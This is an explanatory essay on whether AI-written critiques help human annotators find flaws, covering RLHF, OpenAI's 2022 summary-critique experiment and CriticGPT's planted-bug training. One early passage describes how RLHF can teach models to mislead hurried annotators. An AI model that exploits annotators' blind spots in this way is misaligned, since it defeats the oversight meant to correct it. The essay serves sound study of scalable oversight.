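# Do AI-written critiques make human feedback more thorough? Evidence from summarisation and code review

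## What a critique is and why annotators are shown them

AI companies pay people, called annotators, to judge their systems' answers, then use those judgements to train later versions. Annotators compare summaries with the original articles, check computer programs for bugs, and choose the better of two replies to a question. They miss some problems, such as a fact left out of a summary that only a careful reader of the article would look for, or a bug that makes a program fail only on an unusual input.

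Some developers therefore give annotators a critique to read beside the answer under review. A critique is a written statement of one or more flaws in that answer. It is written by a language model (a system that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT), and a model that does this job is called a critic model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tried critiques on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024. Whether critiques make annotators more thorough depends a good deal on what counts as thoroughness.

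### How ratings train a model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators supply the preferences in the second step. The reward model then rates answers in their place, because paying people to rate every answer would cost too much.

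The preferences usually come as choices between two answers to the same question. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, researchers commonly describe such choices with the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer gets a number, its reward $r$, and the difference between two rewards fixes how often people should prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

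Equal rewards give 50%. If annotators pick answer 1 seven times out of ten, the rewards that fit their choices lie about 0.85 apart.

Suppose answers 1 and 2 are alike except that answer 1 contains an invented quotation. If annotators don't notice that it is invented and the quotation doesn't affect their choice, they split evenly, and the reward model learns no penalty for inventing things. If the quotation makes the answer livelier and seven in ten annotators choose it for that reason, the reward model learns to score such answers 0.85 higher. The last step of training then produces more of them. So training doesn't discourage a flaw that annotators miss, and it encourages the flaw whenever it comes with something they like.

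Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe the same chain in general terms. They distinguish the true quality of an answer (which experts without a time limit could establish, at great expense), the rating that a hurried annotator gives, and the reward model's imitation of that rating. Whatever the annotator overlooks is missing from the rating, and therefore from the reward model's imitation of it. The paper's experiments, which build on this account, are disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs in the set-up and could not reproduce the one result they re-ran with the bugs fixed. In their full text on ICLR Blogposts, they accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and doubt only that the experiments show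 how strong those incentives are when the feedback comes from annotators.

Annotators' habitual errors matter more here than random ones, which tend to cancel out over many ratings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, gives length as an example. Annotators who are tired or cannot easily assess an answer's content may assume that longer answers are better, and the reward model then learns to score longer answers higher.

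RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish training a model. Lambert also lists a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks with verifiable answers, such as sums, where a program can check the result. That leaves annotators with work that no program can check, such as judging a summary or finding faults in code that its tests miss.

### What a critic model produces

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI study on summaries, defines the task as pointing out a flaw in an answer, given the question and the answer. In one example, a model was asked to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king, and it placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. Readers can confirm this from the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

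For code, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) uses a more structured form of critique. Its critic model takes a question and a program and writes comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the program. In one example, a function is supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir", and the program checks this by comparing the start of the file's path with that name. According to the critique, a user could bypass this check with a similarly named directory. This is correct, since "/safedir2" begins with the same characters.

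A critique shows the annotator where to look and why. With only a score out of seven, or a statement that the program has a bug, the annotator would have to decide whether to believe it without that guidance.

### Why checking a flaw is often easier than finding it

The case for critiques rests on people being able to evaluate the assistance more easily than the original answer. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption and illustrate it with code, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. A reader looking for the fault in the "/safedir" program has to think of similarly named directories without any prompting, while a reader checking a fault that has been pointed out has to compare two strings.

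RLHF already relies on people usually being able to judge an answer faster than they could write a good one. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) argue that the same should hold for critiques, since a critique is also a piece of writing. In their example, a reader who would struggle to review a complicated mathematical proof from scratch can still assess somebody else's review, because the reviewer has already identified the steps that matter. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted, but they could quickly judge a few suspect lines flagged by a model. Shah and colleagues also compare this to the class NP in computer science, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to check even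 when nobody knows a quick way to find them.

Critiques are not always easy to check, however. McAleese and colleagues note that annotators may struggle to validate a critique that makes an obscure claim, and that a complex bug may be spread over many lines and hard to explain in a comment. Refuting a false critique can also take longer than confirming a true one. An annotator may need only a single failing input to confirm a true complaint about a program, but has to consult the manual to refute a false one about how an unfamiliar library behaves.

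A further limit, more important for thoroughness, is that the argument covers only the flaws the critique states. An annotator who has confirmed four stated flaws knows no more than before about whether there is a fifth, and must still search for it without the critique's help.

Showing annotators critiques is one of the simplest methods of scalable oversight, which aims to help people judge AI outputs that are too difficult for them to judge unaided. Shah and colleagues, who call this "amplified oversight", say the feedback should be as good as a person would give if they understood all the reasons behind the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it. If an annotator cannot tell whether a critique is right, a second model can criticise it. This leads to debate, in which two copies of a model compete to expose each other's flaws before a human judge. In another proposal, recursive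 reward modelling, people train assistants on easier tasks and then use them to help evaluate harder ones. McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as the first step of recursive reward modelling.

### Counting flaws

Recall and precision, two measures from information retrieval, help assess a critique's quality. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critique reports, and precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real.

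Suppose a summary has five real flaws. An annotator working alone lists two of them, so her recall is two out of five, or 40%, and her precision is 100%. A second annotator, helped by a critic model, lists six flaws, of which four are real. Recall doubles to 80%, but precision falls to 67%.

Precision and recall mean little separately, since a critique that raised every conceivable complaint would have perfect recall and be useless. Even together, they are not enough to decide which critique is better, because they count all flaws equally. McAleese and colleagues illustrate this with two critiques of the same faulty program. The first correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, while the second raises two minor quibbles, both true. The second has higher precision, 100% against 50%, but most programmers would prefer the first.

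### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A critique with 80% recall is more thorough than one with 40%, but the annotator who submitted it may not have searched more thoroughly or reached a better verdict.

The assisted annotator might have arrived at her six flaws in either of two ways. In the first, the critic model supplied all six, and she glanced at each, thought it plausible, and submitted the list without reading the rest of the summary against its source. In the second, the model supplied only C, D and the two false flaws, and she found A and B herself, as the unaided annotator had done. The submitted critiques are identical, with the same recall and precision, but in the first case she did almost no searching of her own, even though the critique became fuller.

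Counting the flaws the annotator reports that the model had not pointed out helps somewhat to tell the two cases apart, but it can mislead. If the model has already listed A and B, an annotator who reads as carefully as before will find them again and have nothing to add. The fairer test is flaw E, which the model missed. If, to use invented figures, 30% of unaided annotators find E and only 10% of assisted ones do, the assisted ones have been searching less. Searching less can be acceptable, because nobody would want the lawyer to reread several thousand pages if the model reliably picked out the bad clauses. But annotators who search less are more likely to miss the flaws that the model does not catch.

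The final judgement can go wrong even when the critiques improve. Suppose the annotator must choose between our summary and a rival with seven flaws, all of equal weight. Alone, she finds two flaws in the first and three in the second, and correctly prefers the first. With help, she makes six complaints about the first, two of them false, and three about the second, all true. She has now found seven real flaws instead of five, but she picks the worse summary. This error matters most for RLHF because the reward model is trained on her choice.

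The goal is a better-trained model, and an accurate choice is only a step towards it. McAleese and colleagues say they assume that better choices lead to a better model, because testing this would mean training one model with critique-assisted annotators and another without, which would be expensive. They add that the assumption might fail because critic models may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and a new bias that runs consistently through the ratings could harm the training.

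### Ways in which help can hurt

Over-reliance means accepting the model's view when it is wrong, so that the person does worse than without help. The assisted annotator who keeps the two false flaws is over-relying, since the annotator working alone reported no false ones. Shah and colleagues warn that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved at all. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the model's view when it is right, as when an annotator deletes flaw C because she distrusts the critic model or cannot be bothered to check. A general warning to be sceptical may well reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

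Anchoring is letting what one is shown first determine where one looks and what one concludes. Even an accurate critique can cause it. If every comment concerns the last paragraph, the annotator may read that paragraph closely and skim the opening, where E is. She accepted only true statements, so none of her decisions looks like a mistake, and the harm shows only in what she left out.

### Why experimenters plant flaws

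All of these definitions depend on somebody knowing which flaws are real, and with ordinary AI outputs, usually nobody does. An experimenter who sees assisted annotators report more flaws cannot tell whether they have become more thorough or more gullible. Saunders and colleagues note that, without further information, a valid critique of a poor answer looks the same as a misleading critique of a good one. Asking other people to judge which flaws are real does not fully solve the problem, because they may share the blind spots being studied.

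Experimenters therefore deliberately put errors into a summary or program and record them. They can then count how many annotators find a planted error with and without help. The error can also serve as flaw E if the critic model's output omits it. McAleese and colleagues add some practical reasons for planting errors. People's preferences between critiques depend partly on style, people have trouble noticing when a critique has missed an important problem, and many unaltered answers contain no severe flaw.

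Planting errors has two weaknesses. The planted errors may not resemble those that models make naturally, which McAleese and colleagues count among the key limitations of their own work. Researchers can also use the list of planted errors to measure recall only for those errors. A summary can contain natural errors too, so a complaint that matches nothing on the list may still be true, and someone has to check it before calculating precision.

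## Critiques of summaries: OpenAI's 2022 experiment

Saunders and colleagues ran the first full test of critiques. OpenAI's annotators, hired as hourly contractors, looked for flaws in short summaries, some with a critic model's help and some without. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a text, such as a character in a story or the duties of a government department. The best evidence comes from flaws planted in the summaries. The critic model resembled GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and is primitive by today's standards, so the size of the effects is mostly of historical interest. But the experiment's design shows where extra critiques come from more clearly than most later work does.

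### How the critic model learned to write critiques

The researchers started with more than 6,000 questions and summaries that annotators had written about some 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They trained a language model to imitate these summaries, had it write more, and asked annotators to criticise the new ones. Each critique had to name one specific problem. Annotators rated its severity as minor, medium, major or critical, each level roughly twice as serious as the one before, and gave it a category: coverage (missing information), accuracy (wrong information), coherence (confusing writing) or other. In a further round, annotators marked whether each critique written by the model was valid and helpful.

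This produced about 15,000 human critiques of summaries for training, along with 42,000 judgements of whether a critique was helpful and 31,000 of whether a summary had any flaw at all. The team then fine-tuned a single model on all of these tasks, so the same model wrote summaries, criticised them and scored the criticisms. Fine-tuning here meant continuing to train a general language model on the annotators' examples until its outputs resembled theirs. The model learned only by imitation, because the team did not then use RLHF, which would have rewarded it for critiques that annotators found useful.

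The model had no way to approve a summary, because its prompt always stated that critiques existed. For a summary about the instruments that accompany Bach's motets, to which the annotator accepted no objection, one of its suggestions was to write the answer as a complete sentence. The researchers needed some way to push such complaints down the list, and used the model's own judgement of helpfulness. Given a critique, the model assigns one probability to the answer "Yes, this is helpful" and another to "No", and the score is

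$$\text{helpfulness score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The suggestion about the complete sentence scored 0.04. The score was only a rough guide. One critique of a summary about a quarrelling couple scored 0.89, but the annotator marked it unhelpful.

### Six annotators for each question

For the main experiment, the team used passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 English words (a token is a word or part of one). The team chose passages longer than those in the critic model's training data because they expected help to matter more on long texts.

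Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and an annotator wrote two, one honest and one meant to mislead. The misleading summary had a serious flaw that readers would take a long time to notice. The annotator also wrote down the planted flaw, and there was usually only one.

Six other annotators who had not seen the text before then reviewed one summary each, so that every summary had one reviewer with help and one without. They were asked to write as many different critiques as they could think of, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. They had no time limit, and were supposed to spend long enough to cover every possible critique at least nine times out of ten. They also rated the summary from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning perfect.

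The researchers sampled eight critiques from the model with varying amounts of randomness, removed duplicates, and showed the rest to annotators in the assisted group, ordered by helpfulness score with the scores visible. A critique was added to an annotator's own form only if the annotator clicked a button to copy it, and the annotator could then edit it or leave it unchanged.

### More flaws found, in about the same time

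Annotators with help wrote about 50% more critiques, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. The main figures are these:

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which the annotator found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of model-written summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaw found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
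| Share of critiques judged valid (misleading summaries) | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques that went beyond the planted flaw | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The most convincing evidence comes from summaries with planted flaws. Showing annotators eight AI-written critiques raised the share who found the flaw from 27% to 45%, but more than half still missed it. The flaws were deliberately hard to spot, so annotators might miss fewer in ordinary summaries.

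The ± figures show one standard deviation on each side, about half the width of the 95% intervals that many readers will expect. The 95% intervals for the planted flaw would run from about 17% to 37% and from 35% to 55%, which overlap slightly. But the 18-point difference is about two and a half times its own standard deviation (if we treat the two groups as independent), and chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. The rise in valid critiques is about three times its standard deviation.

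One worry was that annotators simply accepted whatever appeared on the screen. To check this, the writers of the misleading summaries judged every critique of them, and they considered almost the same share valid when annotators had help as when they did not. If annotators had accepted critiques indiscriminately, the share would probably have dropped much further, because the model had to produce a critique of every summary, even when it had no good one to offer.

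Annotators with help also wrote more false critiques, because they wrote more critiques overall and the share judged valid stayed about the same. Dividing the number of valid critiques by that share gives about 0.85 critiques per misleading summary without help and 1.35 with it. False critiques therefore rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, or about one more false critique for every two more valid ones. The extra critiques are probably worth having if somebody reads them afterwards, but this is less clear if the annotator's overall rating goes straight into training.

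The validity check covered only the misleading summaries, so nobody established which complaints about the model's own summaries were true, even though those summaries matter most for training. The jump from 54% to 78% and the lower ratings show that annotators with help became more critical. They may also have become more accurate, but these figures are not enough to tell. The team had also tried to test directly whether critiques improve choices between two answers, but gave up because the effects were too small to measure without far more work.

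An earlier test varied the number of suggestions annotators received. Those with no suggestions wrote 0.74 critiques per summary, those with four wrote 1.06, and those with eight wrote 1.31. The time they took differed little, at 6.3, 5.8 and 6.3 minutes respectively.

More suggestions led to more critiques, and the last four added nearly as much as the first four. This result is harder to interpret because nobody checked which of the additional critiques were valid. The later suggestions may have exposed real flaws that the earlier ones had missed, or annotators who had been asked for as many critiques as possible may have accepted a fairly steady fraction of the suggestions they saw.

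The times are also a little odd. Annotators with eight suggestions had to read them, decide on each and submit more critiques, yet they took the same six minutes as annotators without suggestions. In the main experiment, each additional critique went with about an additional minute of work. The assisted group must have spent less time on something else, which could have been either typing, since they could click on a suggestion instead of writing a sentence, or reading the passage. The recorded times do not separate the two.

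### A golf course and a court

One of the released samples shows the benefit most clearly. The question was about a man called Mike who disappears in a short story. An annotator wrote an honest summary in which the narrator looks for his co-worker Mike, cannot see him "at the court", and eventually finds him dead. The unassisted annotator gave this summary 7 out of 7 and wrote no critiques.

The assisted annotator saw this suggestion: "The narrator and Mike work at a golf course, not a court." The annotator adopted it, added the words "Correct this", classed it as an accuracy flaw of medium severity, and gave the summary 5 out of 7. Nobody had planted the error, and it is easy to miss because "court" sounds plausible in a story about a sports venue and the rest of the summary makes sense. Once the word is pointed out, a reader can quickly check it against the story. The suggestion's helpfulness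 score was only 0.42, so a stricter cut-off might have removed it.

In another case from the same story, the assisted annotator missed an error that the unassisted annotator caught. In the model's summary, the narrator walks to Mike's cart. The unassisted annotator objected that the narrator runs there after seeing Mike face down on the ground, called this a major flaw, and gave the summary 4 out of 7. The assisted annotator gave it 6 out of 7 and submitted only one minor complaint, adopted unchanged from the model: "The response includes extraneous information not useful for the task." "Major" seems harsh for walking instead of running, but the objection identified a specific error that a reader could check. The adopted complaint fits almost any summary, and the identical sentence appears among the model's critiques of at least three other summaries in the paper's samples.

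These two cases give little evidence of how often the assistance helps. The researchers chose them at random, but only from questions where all three assisted annotators had used at least one suggestion, which leaves out the occasions when the help was useless. A different person also reviewed the summary in each condition, so some of the differences must come from the reviewers themselves.

### Where the extra critiques came from

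Assisted annotators adopted most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15.3% of those. Saunders and colleagues also report that they adopted about as many critiques as unassisted annotators wrote in total. By a rough calculation, for every 100 critiques from the unassisted group, the assisted group submitted about 150, adopting about 100 from the model and writing about 50 themselves, half as many as the unassisted group wrote.

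This doesn't prove that they searched half as hard, since they would have found some of the adopted flaws anyway, but the figures don't show that they searched as hard as before either. The paper doesn't report how often each group found planted flaws that none of the eight suggestions mentioned, which would help settle this. The team released the experiment's data, including the suggestions, the critiques that annotators adopted or wrote, and the planted flaws, so other researchers could try to calculate it.

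A sample about Azerbaijan's government shows how help can change what a person reports. The writer of the misleading summary had inserted a false claim that the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by judges. The unassisted annotator missed it but reported two omissions that looked genuine, one of the ministry's other duties and one of the Prosecutor's Office's. The assisted annotator caught the false claim by adopting a critique about the judges, but reported nothing else.

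In another sample the help seems to have had the opposite effect. An unassisted annotator gave 7 out of 7 to the model's summary of a scene between an old man and a woman in an elevator. The assisted annotator gave it 3 and wrote four critiques. One, which was not in the model's list, was that the woman tells the man she thought he had stopped scamming people, while in the summary she asks him whether he has. Another added details from the story to one of the model's suggestions. Learning of some problems may have made this annotator suspicious enough to read closely. But with only one person in each condition, this annotator may just have been more careful.

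On the misleading summaries, assistance seems to have done little to help annotators find flaws that nobody had planted. Valid critiques that went beyond the planted flaw rose only from an average of 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, and this difference of 0.06 is smaller than its standard deviation of about 0.08, so the true effect could be zero. The small increase is more disappointing because some of these critiques may have come from the model rather than the annotators. Valid critiques as a whole rose by 0.34 per summary. The planted flaw accounts for about 0.18 of this, if we count it once each time an annotator found it, and other flaws account for 0.06. The remaining 0.10 may be further critiques of the planted flaw. In the misleading summary about Mike, for example, the writer claimed that he was hiding in the woods to urinate. The assisted annotator wrote one critique saying that this was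 false and another saying that the summary omitted his death.

The largest increase was also in critiques of minor flaws, though critiques of major and critical flaws increased too. Most of the additional critiques were about coverage, with a modest rise in those about accuracy. Coverage critiques are easy to make because a summary has to leave things out. A critic model can nearly always find some detail in a 2,000-word passage that a one-paragraph summary omits, and the annotator can easily confirm that it is missing. Whether the summary should have included it depends on how long the summary was supposed to be, and people reasonably disagree about that.

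A nitpick can lower a rating as much as a serious flaw. The unassisted annotator gave 7 out of 7 to a model-written summary listing the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. The assisted annotator gave it 5 after adopting the complaint that it did not identify the Treasury as the finance department of the island's government. This is the same drop as in the golf course case, for a fact that the question hardly called for. The ratings were noisy in other ways too. One assisted annotator reported a critical error in a summary and still gave it 7 out of 7. The fall in the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 therefore probably reflects both real flaws and petty ones, in unknown proportions.

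The critic model's training also limits the result, because the model learned from critiques by the same pool of annotators it was now helping. Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make those annotators more careful. The assisted annotator was in effect reading notes in the style of eight colleagues, although other annotators' actual critiques were still rated as more helpful than the model's. Such notes can help a lot with occasional carelessness, because other annotators would have caught a flaw that one overlooks. They help much less with flaws that the whole pool tends to overlook, which are more harmful in RLHF. The researchers considered the model unlikely to write a critique that no annotator would have written.

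### Flaws that a model can detect but not state

A critic model that can recognise a flawed summary may still fail to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this gap by comparing two abilities of the same model. Discrimination is predicting the probability that a summary has any flaw, and critiquing is stating a particular flaw in words that a person can check.

They put the two abilities on a common scale by using each to choose between summaries:

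1. The model writes two summaries in answer to the same question.
2. To test discrimination, the researchers keep the summary to which the model assigns the lower probability of a flaw.
3. To test critiquing, the model writes a critique of each summary, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the summary that comes off better.
4. Annotators judge the quality of the summaries kept by each method.

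Discrimination picked better summaries than critiquing did, so the model's probability must reflect something that its critiques fail to convey. The gap was about as wide for the largest models as for smaller ones, even though larger models wrote more helpful critiques. Showing the person eight critiques of each summary instead of one improved the choices, but they still seemed worse than those based on the model's prediction alone.

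Annotators made the final judgement of quality here, and the main experiment had shown that annotators miss flaws. A separate test avoided this problem by using pairs of summaries in which the researchers knew which one was honest and which was misleading. The researchers could identify the honest summary more reliably from the model's predicted probability of a flaw than from the helpfulness score of its best critique, however many critiques they sampled. They caution that the helpfulness score may have favoured nitpicks over severe flaws, which would make critiques look worse than they were.

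The gap also appeared in a logic puzzle that involves satisfying many conditions at once, but on addition and multiple-choice reading questions, critiquing did better than discrimination. One likely reason is that the critiquing method includes a checker (a program, for these artificial tasks) that throws out false critiques, while the discrimination method relies on the model alone. On easy enough tasks, this advantage outweighs any difficulty in putting a flaw into words.

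A model can predict that readers will find fault with a summary from signs that are not themselves faults, such as a style of writing that tends to go with careless work. In that case there may be no hidden critique to extract. People have a similar difficulty explaining their judgments. Most can tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog at once, but would struggle to write down why the cat is not a dog. The measurements therefore don't show that the model has identified specific flaws that it doesn't report, although OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the company's announcement of the results, comes close to this claim when it describes problems that models "can't or don't articulate".

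Whatever its cause, the gap limits how much critiques can help, because annotators can act only on what they read. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a summary is flawed, but the eight critiques it produces are all vague or wrong. An annotator who correctly rejects all eight is likely to conclude that the summary is fine. Showing the probability as well would warn the annotator, who would then have to search for the flaw unaided or trust the number.

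If developers train a model on ratings from assisted annotators, the model isn't penalised for flaws that the annotator doesn't notice and the critic model can't state. Better critics would leave fewer such flaws, but better writing models may produce subtler ones. In the 2022 results, larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their critiques improved faster than their summaries did. This is encouraging, but it doesn't close the gap between detecting flaws and stating them, because the models also got better at detecting flaws.

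The researchers expected the gap to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks. Evaluating summaries was an easy task. OpenAI estimated that it took only about ten minutes per summary, and acknowledged that the experiment needed repeating on work that people find much harder to judge. Critiques might help more on harder tasks, because easy ones leave less room for improvement. But they might help less if the important flaws become too complicated to state briefly and check.

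### Newer models and summaries

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison on summaries, with one group of annotators reading a newer model's critiques and another working alone. Recent tests with and without assistance have used other tasks, such as fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) and question answering in *Confirmation bias* (2025). The forms of assistance tested in these two papers brought no overall advantage.

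A repeat of the experiment could easily give different results, because both the summaries and the critics have changed. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that human reference summaries scored well below those of leading models, and below even those of the weakest small model it tested. In 2022 the honest human summary was a natural standard of comparison. Model summaries now have fewer obvious flaws, so a critic that must always complain would presumably produce a larger share of nitpicks.

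Newer critics may also flag different problems from the people they help. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) asked models to mark errors in texts generated from data, and propaganda techniques in other texts, and to give reasons. On manual inspection, 56.4% of the marks made by reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and 58.3% of their reasons were completely correct. Human annotators' marks were correct 45.3% of the time, so the models were no less reliable on this measure. Yet the correct model marks covered only 24% of the same characters as the human ones, on the strict count. If that carries over to summaries, which the study did not test, a current critic could catch some problems that annotators miss and that a critic trained to imitate them would miss too. Annotators would still have to reject about two in five of its criticisms, at least with models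 from early 2025.

The unassisted group might do worse than OpenAI's contractors did. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed attention checks, and experts who inspected a sample of the errors they had marked found that slightly over half were not errors. The researchers suspected that workers had marked information as unsupported when they could not quickly find it in a long source. Pointing people to the right part of the source might help, and the 2026 study of conversation summaries did this by highlighting the most similar sentences, without showing a model's verdict at first. Saunders and colleagues had tried adding supporting quotations to their critiques, which saved annotators a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws.

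*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work on summaries. It used two collections of news summaries that people had already labelled as faithful to the article or not. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were asked to look for unsupported statements, and each gave a reason and quoted the offending words. When the two models and the original label did not all agree, two of the paper's authors reviewed the summary again, with the label and both models' reasons in view. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers preferred the models' verdict in about 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other.

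At least one model had reported a flaw in 101 of the 141 reviewed cases, and the reviewers recorded a flaw in 94 of those. In the other 40, only the original human label indicated a flaw, without explanation, and the reviewers upheld it in 13. The models' reports may have been nearly always right and the old labels often wrong, or the reviewers may have found a stated reason with a quotation more persuasive than a bare label. The results fit either explanation because no group of reviewers worked without the models' reasons.

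*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) had already used a design that avoids this problem. Its experts also re-examined examples where a model disagreed with the original label, but they saw the examples in random order, without the label or the model's answer, so no critique could have swayed their verdicts. If one group of experts judged summaries this way and another judged the same summaries with critiques, the difference between their verdicts would show how much the critiques affected people's judgements. Planting flaws in the summaries would show whether the critiques made those judgements more accurate.

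## How CriticGPT was trained to find bugs

The 2022 critic imitated annotators' critiques, so it was unlikely to point out a flaw that all of them would overlook. For its 2024 study of code, OpenAI instead had annotators hide bugs in programs and then judge which critiques found them. It used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, on those judgements. CriticGPT could in principle learn to find bugs that the annotators would have missed in someone else's code, because the annotators only had to check whether a critique described a bug they had hidden themselves.

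### Planting a bug

Annotators started with short programs that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python. They edited each program to introduce a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code.

McAleese and colleagues illustrate this with a function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's version, `[ [] for _ in range(n) ]`, creates n separate empty lists. The annotator changes it to `[ [] ] * n`, which creates one empty list and refers to it n times. Both versions print the same thing at first, so a quick test would miss the bug. But if n is 3 and the user adds a number to the first list, the number appears in all three. The annotator explains in the bug description that the code creates several references to the same list, so changing one changes them all.

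Before submitting the bug, the annotator had an existing critic model critique the altered program three times. If the critic caught the bug every time, the annotator was supposed to plant a trickier one. In the illustration, the critique mentions only that the function's name is not very descriptive, so the annotator can submit the bug.

This test is lenient. A critic that catches a bug 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, will catch it three times in a row only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), so the bug has about an even chance of passing. The researchers didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for themselves. During the project they twice replaced the critic used for checking, so annotators wrote many of the later bugs to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

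The leniency probably helped. Ranking critiques teaches the critic little about finding a bug if all of them miss it. If the critic sometimes catches the bug, annotators can compare critiques that catch it with critiques that miss it.

### Ranking the critiques

The annotator who had planted the bug then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from the annotator's own description. The form asked, on scales from 1 to 7, whether each critique

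- pointed out the planted bug;
- missed any clear and severe problem (the basis of the study's comprehensiveness rating);
- contained a nitpick;
- contained a hallucinated bug, meaning a problem that does not exist;
- was concise.

Finally, annotators rated how good each critique was relative to the others. They typically rated their own critiques more generously than independent raters did, though they sometimes judged a model's critique to be more helpful or comprehensive than their own.

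Judging critiques is much easier when the annotator knows the bug. With `[ [] ] * n`, the annotator can start by checking which critiques mention the shared list. Annotators agreed far more often about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was ChatGPT's ordinary output, and agreed significantly more when the code had planted bugs. Some of that improvement may be due to severity, since planted bugs were more severe on average and a critique that misses a severe bug is easier to mark down.

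Agreement among annotators matters because the next step trains a reward model to predict their rankings. If nine in ten annotators prefer the critique that catches the bug, the two critiques' rewards should differ by about 2.2 under the Bradley–Terry model. If only six in ten prefer it, the difference shrinks to 0.4, and a modest sample of rankings could easily put the two in the wrong order by chance.

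To test whether planting bugs helped, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on rankings for unaltered code. These critics did much worse on natural bugs as well as planted ones. The researchers suspect that disagreements among annotators produced a poorer reward model. The evidence for the drop is weaker than for their main results, because GPT-4 did the grading instead of annotators and the paper reports no figures for this comparison.

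The final critics were trained on both altered and unaltered programs. Dividing the published total lengths by the average lengths gives about 7,300 altered programs and 5,700 unaltered ones. This is a smaller majority than the paper suggests when it describes the "large majority" of the data as coming from planted bugs.

### Training against the reward model

CriticGPT started from the same partly trained model as ChatGPT, and the researchers then trained it to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. They estimated by simple extrapolation that, without this extra training, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT.

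The training also made the critic cautious. CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques could be less comprehensive on natural bugs, partly because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. OpenAI had also used less computation to fine-tune it than to fine-tune ChatGPT. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of computation.

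### Searching for a longer critique

To get more out of the cautious critic, the researchers added a search that runs each time it writes a critique. They call it Force Sampling Beam Search. Because every comment follows a quoted passage, the researchers could make the model raise another complaint by making it begin another quotation:

1. The software inserts the marker that opens a quotation. The model has to quote a piece of the program and comment on it, and it does this four times, producing four candidate critiques.
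2. The reward model scores the four candidates, and the software keeps the best two.
3. The software removes any sign that these two critiques have ended and inserts the marker again. The model continues each of them in four ways, which gives eight longer candidates.
4. The software again keeps the best two and repeats the process, for four rounds in all.

The first round produces four candidates and the other three produce eight each, so the total is

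$$4 \times (2 \times 3 + 1) = 28$$

The software then picks a winner from all 28, including the short ones from the early rounds, by choosing the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + \text{length modifier} \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Suppose critique A has a reward score of 2.0 and quotes two passages, while critique B has a reward score of 1.4 and quotes four. A wins by 2.2 to 1.8 with a length modifier of 0.1, but B wins by 3.4 to 3.0 if the modifier is 0.5. B's reward score is 0.6 lower and it quotes two more passages, so it wins whenever the modifier is above 0.3.

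The researchers tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five quoted passages, and used the one that averaged four for most of their results. Running the search on ChatGPT with the same reward model made its critiques more comprehensive, but they still contained too many false or petty complaints to match CriticGPT's precision.

### Recall against precision

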